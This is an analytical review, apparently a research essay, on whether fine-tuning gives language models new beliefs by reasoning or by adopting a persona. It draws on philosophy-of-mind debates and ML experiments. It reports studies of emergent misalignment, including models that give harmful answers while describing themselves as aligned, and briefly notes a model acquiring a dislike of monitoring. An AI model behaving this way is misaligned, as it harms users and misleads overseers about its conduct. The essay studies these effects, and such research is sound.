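In the strictest version of the view, fine-tuning is only conditioning, so a trained model is still the original predictor and differs only in how much weight it gives each possible author. Marks and colleagues judge this somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the user will give the chatbot a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, the user will ask for help poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. A pure predictor of users should treat the coin as fair, so the Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

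The effect of training order is a further problem, because under Bayes' rule the same evidence gives the same weights in any order. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained models on harmful advice and on examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious. When the claims of consciousness came last, the models gave fewer harmful answers than after harmful advice alone and described themselves as less misaligned. When the claims came first, the rate of harmful answers hardly changed and the models described themselves as more misaligned. This is likely because later training partly overwrites earlier training, which Bayes' rule does not account for.

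The simulator view also doesn't specify which part of the network changes. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe answers on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers on others, such as home repairs. After a standard statistical transformation, the rates for each pair of topics rose together along roughly the same line in every model. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. This is roughly what we would expect on the simulator view, since a model that gave more weight to a single reckless character would give worse advice on every topic.

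Mukherjee and colleagues restricted training to either the first three or the last three layers of the network. In all ten pairs of topics, unsafe behaviour on the new topic rose less steeply with unsafe behaviour on the trained topic when they updated the last three layers. Both versions learned from the same examples, so they had the same evidence about the author. The choice of layers made little difference for excessive flattery, so this problem for the simulation view may not affect every trait.

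Tim Hua proposed a refinement in a comment on Marks and colleagues' post. Hua describes a pre-trained network as containing many text-generating processes, most of which resemble personas. These processes differ in how common or simple they are and in how far they are from the model's current state. On this proposal, training makes the smallest change that fits the data, so it tends to arrive at a process that is both near and common. Emergent misalignment would then occur because the nearest and most common source of insecure code is a character who is malicious in general. Hua suggests testing the idea with documents about invented assistants who share one taste and differ in others.

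Because the starting point matters, the proposal could allow for effects of training order that plain conditioning cannot. It also changes what to expect from training a helpful chatbot to assert determinism. The nearest process that asserts it may be the same chatbot with one new opinion, in which case the model would adopt few associated views. A determinist essayist may be a more common source of such text but is further from the chatbot. Hua gives no rule for weighing distance against frequency, so the proposal cannot yet predict which of the two the training would reach.

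### Whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour its persona explains. They describe a range of possibilities, mainly in terms of where goals come from:

- **The operating system.** The network is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. Post-training may add simple devices such as a content filter, but no new source of goals.
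- **The router.** Post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. If developers reward user engagement, for example, the mechanism could keep switching to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if none of the personas has that aim.
- **The shoggoth.** The network is an alien agent, named after a fictional monster, that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own and could stop.

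Some of their observations count against the strongest shoggoth picture. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. They saw no sign of coherent goals in such cases. They find it plausible that much more post-training will make personas a less complete explanation, but report no clear sign of this during 2025.

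The router could affect which beliefs a model expresses as well as which goals it pursues. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two personas: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither persona would be lying. Similarly, a model trained on determinism might voice a determinist in philosophical discussions and the old Assistant when a user describes a burglary. Its recommended sentence would then stay at three years, even though each persona reasoned consistently from its own beliefs.

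### How coherent the misaligned persona is

If training on insecure code makes a model play a villain, the villain's traits should be consistent with one another. Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data. They measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 350 questions, counting the worst of ten attempts. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

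Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent personas. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The researchers call these inverted personas.

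In a further test, each model had to pick out its own answer from a pair. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99% of its most harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones, so it behaved badly while describing itself as good. Llama 3.1 70B showed a weaker version of the same split between the two groups of datasets.

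A defender of the simulator view could answer that villains lie, but then the models trained on financial advice should have lied too, and they readily described themselves as misaligned. The defender could also say that some training data favour a dishonest villain and other data a frank one. That may be true, but Weckauff and colleagues could not identify what distinguishes the two groups of datasets, so this defence does not predict which villain will appear. They suggest that some data strengthen the traits behind harmful answers without much affecting the traits behind self-description, which fits a loose collection of traits better than a single character.

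Costa and Vicente raise the possibility that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had each model answer 30 questions about moral values as 100 different people, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, the answers moved towards the ends of the scale. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The models' measured consistency when answering the same question as the same person also fell, by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

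Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, and the rest from harmful content. The inconsistency does not seem to reflect a general loss of ability, since none of the four models did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o got all 300 answers right on a task that required looking up numbers in a table.

*R²A* separates selecting a persona from realising it. In those terms, a change in the Assistant's character would alter the selection weights p(z | D), whereas damage of this kind would alter p(y | x, z), the way each character answers. Costa and Vicente think emergent misalignment involves both. If so, some of a misaligned model's strange answers come from portraying its character badly, and are weak evidence about what that character is.

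### What the formula rules out

If z may be any author, the formula rules out nothing, because for every possible set of answers one can imagine an author who would give exactly those answers. Any behaviour, including flawless reasoning from determinism to an eighteen-month sentence, is then a weighted mixture of authors. Marks and colleagues also attribute some odd behaviour to bad simulation. When Claude Haiku 4.5 first denied and then affirmed that 3 + 5 = 8, they suggested that the network had failed to reconcile contradictory beliefs about the Assistant. This may well be correct, but both lifelike and unlifelike behaviour can then fit the theory.

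Researchers can get testable predictions from the formula if, before training the model, they list the types of author, estimate from pre-training text how often each type holds each view, and assume that training changes only the weight on each type. In the worked example, the determinists' weight rose by 0.54. Every other view should then change by 0.54 times the difference in how common it is among determinists and among everyone else. A liking for science fiction, with a difference of 30 percentage points, should rise by about 16 points. A view equally common in both groups should not change, and no view's frequency in the model's answers should rise above its frequency among determinists.

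This restricted version could turn out to be false. Suppose that half of the determinists in the training text favour milder sentences, but the trained model recommends them 80% of the time. Changing the weights on the listed authors could not produce that result. A defender might add another type to the list, such as a determinist who works out the consequences of the belief more carefully than most. But the text contains few examples of this author's opinions, so the model would have to derive them from determinism and the bridge premises, as the inference route describes.

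## The view that the two cannot be cleanly separated

Suppose a language model simulates a determinist who works out the consequences of determinism more carefully than most. Its answers then come from both a persona and reasoning, so it may be a mistake to ask which one produced them. Four arguments support this view, although each leaves part of the original question unanswered.

### The network simulates while the character infers

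Suppose a novelist writes a scene in which a detective deduces who committed a murder. The novelist's writing explains how the accusation came to be in the text, and the detective's deduction explains why it is made in the story, so the two explanations are compatible. In the same way, a network might simulate a determinist who infers that a burglar deserves less punishment.

Marks and colleagues use this difference between author and character to explain mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may share the mistaken belief. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry", they suggest, the network itself probably lacks the correct count, so it cannot write an Assistant who has it.

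The example also shows that the argument leaves open how an author arrives at a character's deduction. A novelist can have the detective name the right culprit because the novelist has worked through the clues, or because the culprit in this sort of book is usually the butler. The accusation on the page is the same either way, so attributing the deduction to the detective does not tell us which method the novelist used.

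The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains that cognitive scientists often follow David Marr in separating the task a system performs, the procedure it uses and the physical structure that carries out the procedure. "Answer as a determinist would" describes a task, which a network could perform by reasoning from determinism or by recalling what determinists tend to say. "The network simulates" and "the character infers" can therefore both be true, but whether the network takes the inference route or the persona route is a question about its procedure.

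### Simulating someone with an unfamiliar belief

Personas may also depend on inference. To simulate someone with an unfamiliar belief, such as Andreas's imagined writer who thinks rutabagas are sentient, a model would have to work out what follows from that belief. Philosophers have debated a similar claim about people since 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper on how we understand other minds.

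Many philosophers and psychologists held that people use a theory to predict one another's behaviour. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols describe this theory as a stored body of information, or perhaps misinformation, about psychological processes and how they lead to behaviour. Most people could not state the theory, just as they could not state the grammar of their language. One of its rules might be that people normally decide to do what they believe will bring about an outcome they want.

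Gordon and Heal proposed instead that people use their own minds as models. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, recounts Gordon's example of someone imagining footsteps in the basement. This person feeds the pretend fact into their ordinary decision-making and sees what they would decide, without acting on it. To predict what another person would do, they first adjust for relevant differences between that person and themselves.

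Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern. Heal accepts that people may know general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action, but holds that to predict where several particular beliefs will lead, people have to entertain those beliefs themselves and follow the implications. Heal later called this "co-cognition". Heal (2003), in *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, treats it as an a priori claim about people's abilities, separate from any empirical hypothesis about the mechanisms behind those abilities. If something similar held for language models, simulating a determinist would require reasoning from determinism, so the persona mechanism would include the inference mechanism.

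Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply with an invented religion. Pam, a follower, believes that a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear". Jack is an atheist to whom these words mean nothing, and he does not know whether Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear. After hearing four more of Pam's beliefs, including that hostile bekongs succeed unless their victim has been "debinated", Jack can work out that she does expect it, even though he cannot think about bekongs.

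In another version, Jack doesn't even understand the words that connect the statements. He knows only that when members of a sect have accepted a sentence of the form "p * q" for more than three days, they also come to accept "%q". He can still predict a member's next belief by following this pattern in what believers come to think, much as a model might if it knew only which opinions tend to occur together in determinists' writing.

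Nichols and Stich accept a weaker claim, that people normally rely on co-cognition and would be lost without it, but they call it "a banal truth that no one has ever questioned". This claim still supports a limited version of the argument, that a model probably has to use inference to simulate people who hold a belief when its training text doesn't record what they go on to think. Determinism falls outside this version because the training text contains plenty of what determinists go on to think.

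Even if simulating an unusual believer requires inference, inference does not require simulating anyone, so the two are still distinct. Heal grants that we can imagine a thinker who cannot think about other people's thoughts. Similarly, long multiplication requires addition, but they are different procedures, and someone can add without being able to multiply.

### Predictions about lottery tickets and mugs

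Stich and Nichols looked for an experiment that would show whether people predict others by theory or by simulation. If people use a theory, they should go wrong wherever it is false or incomplete. They should do better if they simulate, by running their own decision-making on pretend beliefs, because they probably share any quirks in the other person's decision-making.

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, discuss two quirks of this sort. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked a higher price for it than people who had been handed one. Other participants watched a video of someone either choosing a ticket or being handed one, and predicted the selling price. Those who saw the person choose did not predict a higher price. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, people examined a mug,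 imagined owning it and named the lowest price they would accept for it. When they received such a mug shortly afterwards, they asked for more than they had predicted. Stich and Nichols concluded that people make these predictions from a theory that leaves out both effects.

Heal replied that false beliefs can distort a simulation as well. For example, someone who simulates a friend's decision about a job may reject the result because an acquaintance of the friend expects a different answer. Stich and Nichols agreed, and added that the distortion can come earlier. A predictor who wrongly thinks that all devout Catholics expect to go to Hell for working in a hospital that performs abortions will start the simulation from the wrong beliefs. A predictor who is furious about erased computer files may reason differently from a calm person. Stich and Nichols withdrew their claim that simulation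 is immune to misinformation, but neither they nor Heal thought such distortions explained the errors about tickets and mugs.

Heal's own explanation was that simulation reproduces only rational steps, and that valuing a mug more because you own it isn't rational. Stich and Nichols objected that what counts as rational seems to change to fit the results. When Kahneman and Tversky described two travellers who had missed their flights, one by five minutes and the other by thirty, 96% of people said the first would be more upset. That prediction is probably correct, but it is hard to see why the first traveller's reaction is more rational than the mug owner's. Stich and Nichols suggested dropping the appeal to rationality. Some mental processes may respond to imagined beliefs as well as real ones, others may not, and only experiments can show which do.

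To adapt the test for a language model, researchers could teach it the false generalisation that determinists favour long prison sentences, without giving it any new argument about what offenders deserve. If a model trained on determinism then recommended a longer sentence for the burglar, a profile of determinists would evidently be affecting its answer. But this would not rule out inference, as the exchange with Heal shows. The false generalisation might lead the model to give its simulated determinist different bridge premises, such as a strong concern with preventing future crime, and then reason from those.

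### Whether simulation collapses into theory

Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative to theory. He argued that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge and wonders what they will do when the wind blows must rely on their knowledge of physics, so imagining someone else's beliefs should likewise depend on a theory of minds. Heal and the philosopher Alvin Goldman answered that people resemble one another in ways they don't resemble bridges, and can therefore simulate each other using their own minds instead of a theory. This answer is less secure for a language model, which is built very differently from the people it simulates, though the model could still reuse reasoning it learned from human text.

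Davies and Heal discuss a subtler way in which the distinction between using a theory and simulating could fail. According to an account that Davies had developed, a person tacitly knows a theory if the causes of their conclusions have the same structure as the theory. These causes must include a separate element for each of the theory's principles, and the elements must work together as the principles do in a proof. Heal imagines someone who carries a spare heart for experiments. When they subject it to the equivalent of climbing three flights of stairs, it speeds up to 120 beats a minute. Each feature of this heart, such as its size, affects a whole group of answers, just as a principle in a theory of hearts would. By Davies's standard, the person has a tacit theory of hearts, even though they only run experiments on a heart. Someone who simulates other minds would have a tacit theory of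 minds for the same reason.

If a trained model answered as a careful determinist would, and changing one premise changed all the answers that depend on it, then by Davies's standard it would have a tacit theory of careful determinists. But a model reasoning from determinism would behave the same way.

Davies's solution depends on whether someone simulating a believer imagines "I believe that penguins waddle" or simply imagines that penguins waddle. In the second case, the thoughts are about penguins, so reasoning from one to the next does not apply a theory of minds. Heal objects that the whole simulation still begins with "she believes that penguins waddle" and ends with a prediction about her.

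This objection has less force in the burglary example, because the user asks for a fair sentence, not for what anyone thinks. So one can reasonably ask whether the network, in reaching its answer, represents "earlier causes fix every choice" or "this speaker thinks that earlier causes fix every choice". Heal suspected that questions of this kind might have no clear answer in the brain, and asked what would happen if it turned out to be "a great connectionist tangle". A language model is such a tangle too, but researchers can record and alter the activity of every unit in it.

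### Text that already contains the inferences

Since believers write down many of their inferences, imitating them can look like reasoning. Models also learned to reason largely by predicting text in which people reason, so one could go further and argue that inference is itself a kind of imitation and that there is no distinction between the two.

However, how someone learned a skill doesn't settle how they use it. A child may learn long division by copying a teacher's worked examples and later divide numbers the teacher never used. It would be misleading to say that the child is still only imitating the teacher. A model could likewise learn how to reason by training on other people's arguments, then apply that skill to a belief whose consequences nobody has written about.

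The record of what believers have said also doesn't cover every question. Suppose an invented country adds a year to a criminal's sentence for every free choice involved in the crime. If determinism is true and rules out free choice, a court should add nothing. Determinists have not discussed this rule, so a model cannot repeat their verdict on it. It might still guess correctly, because determinists tend to favour leniency. A better question would have an implied answer harsher than the one determinists usually give. For instance, the country might instead take a year off for every free choice to cooperate with the police, in which case the court should take nothing off.

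The record also contains bad inferences. Some people conclude from determinism that effort is pointless because the outcome is already fixed. This doesn't follow, since the effort may be one of the causes of the outcome. A model that copied determinists would sometimes repeat this mistake, but a model that reasoned well from determinism would not. The shared record therefore makes the two routes hard to tell apart when an argument is familiar and sound, but much less so in other cases.

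### Whether believing is more than behaving like a believer

The remaining argument is about what belief is. Dennett holds that we attribute beliefs to make sense of a system's behaviour. Nichols and Stich quote him as writing that a system's beliefs are "those it ought to have", given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and its history. Eric Schwitzgebel gives a dispositional account, in which believing something means matching closely enough a stereotype of how believers act, think and feel. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go there when they want one and be surprised to find none.

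If either account is right, a model that thoroughly adopted the persona of a determinist might, by doing so, believe determinism. There would be no further fact about whether it really believed determinism or only behaved in every way like someone who did. The definition of belief used here, a stable tendency to treat a statement as true, is also dispositional, so it cannot be used to reject this argument. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include conscious experience, however, so a model without conscious experience could match them only in part.

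But the dispositions that make up a belief are only some of the dispositions of its typical holder. A determinist who hates science fiction believes determinism just as much as one who loves it. Believing determinism involves drawing conclusions from it, but doesn't require sharing other determinists' tastes. A dispositional account therefore still distinguishes the views a belief implies from those merely associated with it. It also leaves open which mechanism produces a model's dispositions, since different mechanisms could produce the same ones.

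David Chalmers distinguishes playing a character from realising one. An actor who plays Macbeth does not acquire Macbeth's ambition, and usually has different aims, such as pleasing the audience. A system realises a character if the character's dispositions are actually its own and guide what it does. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the chatbots we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has these states if we can interpret its behaviour as believing or desiring, whether or not the states are genuine. In his view, the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware.

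A model that realises a determinist both believes determinism and speaks as a determinist, which weakens the contrast between holding the belief and merely voicing it. The determinist's leniency could still come from either reasoning from the belief or adopting the persona, and realisation does not explain which.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects to Chalmers by pointing out that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. ELIZA worked by matching keywords and turning users' statements into questions. If such a simple program can have quasi-desires, finding a quasi-belief in a model reveals little about the mechanism behind it.

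### A strong and a weak persona thesis

Much of the disagreement comes from using "the model adopts a persona" for two different claims. On the strong persona thesis, the model imitates the typical holder of a belief, including that person's errors and associated views. On the weak persona thesis, it simulates some competent thinker who holds the belief. The two have different consequences for the determinist model:

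| What researchers ask about | Inference route | Strong persona thesis | Weak persona thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burglar's sentence | Depends on the bridge premises | Matches what typical determinists favour | Depends on the bridge premises |
| Whether effort is pointless | No | Yes, as often as typical determinists say so | No |
| Liking hard science fiction | No change | Moves towards the rate among determinists | No change |
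| A legal rule nobody has discussed | Whatever follows from the premises | No definite prediction | Whatever follows from the premises |

Researchers can test the strong thesis by comparing the model's answers with estimates of what people who hold the belief typically think. The thesis would be weakened if the model drew sound conclusions that typical determinists rarely draw, or if it avoided their common mistakes and acquired none of their unrelated tastes. The thesis fits the case of the model that learned archaic bird names and then answered that the United States has 38 states, but it predicts little about beliefs without a typical holder, such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F.

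The weak thesis gives the same predictions as inference. Let B be the trained belief, K the model's other beliefs, and f(B, K, x) the answer that a competent thinker with those beliefs would give to question x. A model that reasons competently for itself answers f(B, K, x), while a model that simulates a competent thinker with belief B and other beliefs K′ answers f(B, K′, x). When K′ and K are the same, the answers are the same for every question.

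There is some reason to expect K′ and K to be nearly the same. Stich and Nichols imagine one of them, in 1997, predicting what the other would conclude if President Clinton died. The obvious prediction is that Al Gore would become president, but this assumes the other believes that Gore is vice president, which they had never discussed. They suggest that people fill such gaps with their own beliefs unless they have a reason not to. A model that did this would be simulating a thinker who shares all its beliefs, including the new one, and it is hard to say what the word "simulating" adds in that case.

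If K′ and K differ, we need to know where the difference came from. Suppose a model normally takes a compatibilist view of punishment. After training, it argues validly from the premise that determinism rules out desert to the conclusion that the burglar deserves no punishment. It may have taken that premise from a profile of typical determinists and then reasoned from it, in which case part of its answer would come from the persona route. This blend of the two mechanisms would produce a valid argument, and only the choice of premises would reveal the profile's influence.

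Researchers who defend a persona explanation therefore need to say which thesis they mean. Evidence for the strong thesis, such as a new taste for science fiction, does not support the weak one, which cannot explain such a taste. Asking whether any persona was involved is not useful, since some persona will fit any set of answers. The remaining question is whether the profile of the belief's typical holder changes the model's answers in ways that the belief and the model's existing premises do not explain. Inside the network, the question is whether the steps leading to an answer represent facts about the world or about the speaker.

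## What mixed and graded mechanisms would look like

A model could combine the inference route and the persona route in at least four ways. It could switch between them from one answer to the next, or blend both in every answer. In a cascade, the persona would determine which premises the model reasons from, or whether it draws implications at all. With a shared core, a single internal change would contribute to both the views that follow from the belief and the views that believers tend to hold but that don't follow from it.

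### Switching between routes

Suppose a model would give the burglar twelve months if it reasoned from determinism and twenty-four if it spoke as a typical determinist. A model that blended the two influences might give about eighteen months every time. A model that switched between them would give twelve months in some conversations and twenty-four in others. If it used each route half the time, its average would also be eighteen, so researchers have to look at the individual answers to distinguish switching from blending.

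Asking two questions in the same conversation can help researchers distinguish a model that switches between mechanisms from one that blends them. One question should have an implied answer that determinists do not usually give, and the other should concern a taste that determinists share but that does not follow from determinism. A switching model might reason from the belief in half of its conversations and adopt the persona in the other half. When reasoning, it might give the implied answer 90% of the time and express the shared taste 10% of the time, with the figures reversed when it adopts the persona. Overall, it would give each response in 50% of conversations but both in only 9%. A blending model with the same overall rates and independent answers would give both in 25%.

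However, repeated sampling can fail to reveal a switch. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose the first of five options half the time and the last option the other half. It chose the same option in all 200 calls. When it answered survey questions as a described person, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question. A chatbot evenly balanced between two routes might therefore show only one of them. Rewording the questions and reordering the options between calls restored some variation.

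Two clusters of answers might also come from two personas, with no inference in either. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a test in which a model repeatedly resampled its answers to 16 questions to make them fit together better. Its scientific answers took on the style of its emotional ones, and it eventually described photosynthesis as "biochemical becoming". The paper describes the set-up as lightly cherry-picked, but the result shows how answers can cluster by style alone.

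### Blending both influences

A simple formula can describe a blend. Let P(y) be the probability that the trained model expresses view y:

logit P(y) = b + αI + βS + γIS

The logit of a probability P is its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). I is 1 if the view is implied and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 if the view is associated and 0 otherwise. b sets the rate for views that are neither. α measures how much being implied raises the rate, β measures how much being associated raises it, and γ is any extra effect when a view is both.

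If b = −1, α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the logit for a view that is both implied and associated is −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, or a probability of 62%. The last column of the table shows the case where only γ raises the logit, with α = β = 0 and γ = 1.5.

| Kind of view | Blend (γ = 0) | Only γ matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27% | 27% |
| Associated only | 38% | 27% |
| Implied only | 50% | 27% |
| Both | 62% | 62% |

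The two versions agree about views that are both implied and associated, such as a milder sentence for the burglar. If researchers test only these views, I and S are always 1 and the formula becomes b + (α + β + γ). Adding views that are neither implied nor associated would let them estimate b, and so the total of 1.5. But however many questions of these two kinds they asked, they could not tell whether the effect came from inference, the persona, or a mixture of them. To estimate α and β, they also need views that are only implied and views that are only associated.

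They also need a suitable control, because fine-tuning can change answers for reasons unrelated to either route. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to support teams from the American South and another to support teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their political answers, but in much the same way, including more support for both gun rights and abortion. If Terry had compared each copy only with the original model, these changes might have looked like the effect of a regional persona. Comparing the two copies suggests a β near zero, though the study asked only nine questions.

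Some evidence suggests that influences on a model can add up in logits. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a character, such as a moral nihilist or a psychopath. They also steered the model's internal activity towards that character. A formula that added the effects of the examples and the steering, with no interaction between them, predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. But both influences pushed towards the same persona, so the experiment does not show that reasoning from a belief and adopting a persona would combine in this way.

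Their results also show why a sudden change in behaviour need not be a switch. Raising the logit by 1 increases the probability of a view from about 2% to 5% if the logit starts at −4, but from 38% to 62% if it starts at −0.5. An influence that steadily raises the logit can therefore have little visible effect at first and then a large one.

Even a very good fit would describe only the model's behaviour, and α and β do not stand for parts of the network. On the weak persona thesis, a model that simulated a determinist could have the same α as one that reasoned for itself.

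### A persona that governs the reasoning

In a cascade, the model reasons, but its persona affects which premises it uses. For example, a compatibilist model might take a premise about desert from the profile of typical determinists. The persona might also determine whether the model reasons at all, since a character with no patience for philosophy could accept determinism and never connect it to the burglar.

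If the persona supplies the premises, γ should be large, since the model would mostly draw the implications that typical holders of the belief draw. But a large γ is not conclusive, because models have seen more examples of the arguments that believers often make and may therefore be better at them. A stronger sign would be that α depended on the persona, so that the same trained belief led to implied answers from one character and not from another.

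Wu and colleagues report something similar for factual knowledge. They trained some models on the belief that they were incapable and others on the opposite belief. When the models had to answer factual questions, the two groups got about the same number right. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both groups had answered correctly. The training left their knowledge almost unchanged but affected whether they used it. A model could withhold an inference from determinism in the same way, although this experiment tested recall rather than inference.

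A persona can also change how a model assesses what it reads. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models real media content and found that partisan personas made their endorsements more polarised, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models without personas. The models did not reproduce the human pattern of motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they already favour. Partisan personas may therefore introduce a bias that models would not otherwise show. Neither paper trained a new belief into a model, so the evidence for a cascade is indirect.

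### One internal change behind both

Training on determinism might instead strengthen a single internal representation that affects both the model's arguments about what people deserve and its taste in novels. The views determinism implies and the views associated with it would then become more common together, and removing the change would weaken both.

Out-of-context reasoning can work through such a change. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including the hidden cities and functions. They restricted training to one layer and compared what it added to the model's internal activity on different texts. The additions pointed in nearly the same direction, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Training a single direction from scratch worked at least as well as ordinary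 fine-tuning on three of the four tasks. (All the methods did badly on the remaining one.)

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept and uses it for many purposes. For example, strengthening its representation of caution makes it both choose safer options and describe itself as cautious. If its representation of determinism worked the same way, changing it could affect answers that seem to have different causes.

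Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that real implications and mere associations can come from the same learning process. They taught five models which cities some fictitious people lived in, and which languages a fifth of those people spoke. The models then inferred the languages of the rest, such as French for someone living in Paris. The models also learned arbitrary pairings, such as between a person's city and the programming language they use. Gemma-2-9B ranked the right answer at or near the top of ten candidates for both kinds of pairing. All five models did better on the real pairing, probably because it agreed with what they already knew.

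Wu and colleagues' results are also consistent with a shared core. A single pattern, scaled up or down for each of the five kinds of question not used in training, described the changes in their models' answers as well as five separate patterns did. It remains unclear whether this core represents a claim about the world or a fact about the speaker.

### How one quantity can look like two mechanisms

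Psychologists have had a similar debate about human reasoning. Evans and Stanovich (2013) hold that fast, automatic processes supply a default response, which slower reasoning can override. On the rival view, people judge all arguments on one scale of strength. Supporters of the two-process view often point to dissociations, in which some condition affects one kind of judgement more than another. For example, when people have little time to judge an argument, they are swayed less by its logical validity and more by how believable its conclusion is.

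A single process can produce a dissociation too. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* describes a parallel dispute about memory. People sometimes say they "remember" an item and sometimes only that they "know" they have seen it. These responses might come from two kinds of memory, or from one signal that has to be stronger for people to say "remember" than "know".

The same could happen in a language model. Say that training increases one quantity, x, and that the model expresses an implied view with a logit of x and an associated view with a logit of x − 3:

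| Amount of training | x | Implied view | Associated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Medium | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Heavy | 4 | 98% | 73% |

Between light and medium training, the implied view gains 38 points and the associated view gains 22. Between medium and heavy training, the implied view gains only 10 points and the associated view gains 46. Only x changed. The associated view requires a higher x, and the implied view has little left to gain as it nears 100%. The shift in gains therefore doesn't mean that the model first learned to reason from the belief and then took on a persona.

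State-trace analysis can test whether a single underlying quantity could explain both response rates. Researchers plot one rate against the other, with one point per experimental condition. They assume only that neither rate falls when the underlying quantity rises. If there is only one quantity, the points should lie on a curve that never turns downwards, apart from random error. A second quantity is needed if, for example, the rates are 70% for implied views and 20% for associated views in one condition, but 50% and 40% in another. A single quantity would have to be higher in the first condition to explain the implied views and higher in the second to explain the associated views.

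*Interactions of working and long-term memory* explains that the method needs at least two manipulations. If researchers varied only the amount of training, two separate mechanisms could both grow with training and still produce one rising curve. Researchers could also vary whether the training data are in the first or third person.

*Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied state-trace analysis to 16 datasets from papers cited by Evans and Stanovich. Most of the papers did not report how much individual results varied, so Stephens and colleagues had to try several values. Six of the datasets gave significant evidence of more than one underlying quantity at the lowest value, and none did at the higher values. This shows that much of the evidence for two reasoning processes was weaker than it looked, though it does not prove that people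 reason by a single process. *The dimensionality of reasoning* (Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from three new experiments, in which one process could explain both inductive and deductive judgements.

Even if state-trace analysis showed two quantities in a language model, they might not be inference and persona. One could be damage from fine-tuning.

### What might move the balance

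How common a belief is in the training text could strongly affect both α and β, though this is still conjecture. A model trained on text with many determinists in it has a detailed profile to imitate, which should raise β. The same text also contains many arguments from determinism, which should make the implications easier to draw and raise α. A belief that hardly anyone holds, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, should have a β near zero.

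The effects of model size have been easier to measure, at least for each route separately. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment only in the two with more than 200 billion parameters that had already been trained as assistants. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67, and 0.90 for training on medical data. If emergent misalignment is a persona effect, larger models may be more susceptible to the persona route. But they also seem to get better at reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the same worked mathematics. The larger ones tended to learn reasoning that transferred to other problems, while the smaller ones tended to copy its surface form. It is therefore unclear whether greater size favors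 the persona route or reasoning.

Differences between models other than size also matter. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained several models to claim consciousness and found that other preferences, such as a dislike of monitoring, changed most in GPT-4.1. The effect was smaller in DeepSeek-V3.1, the most strongly affected of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models.

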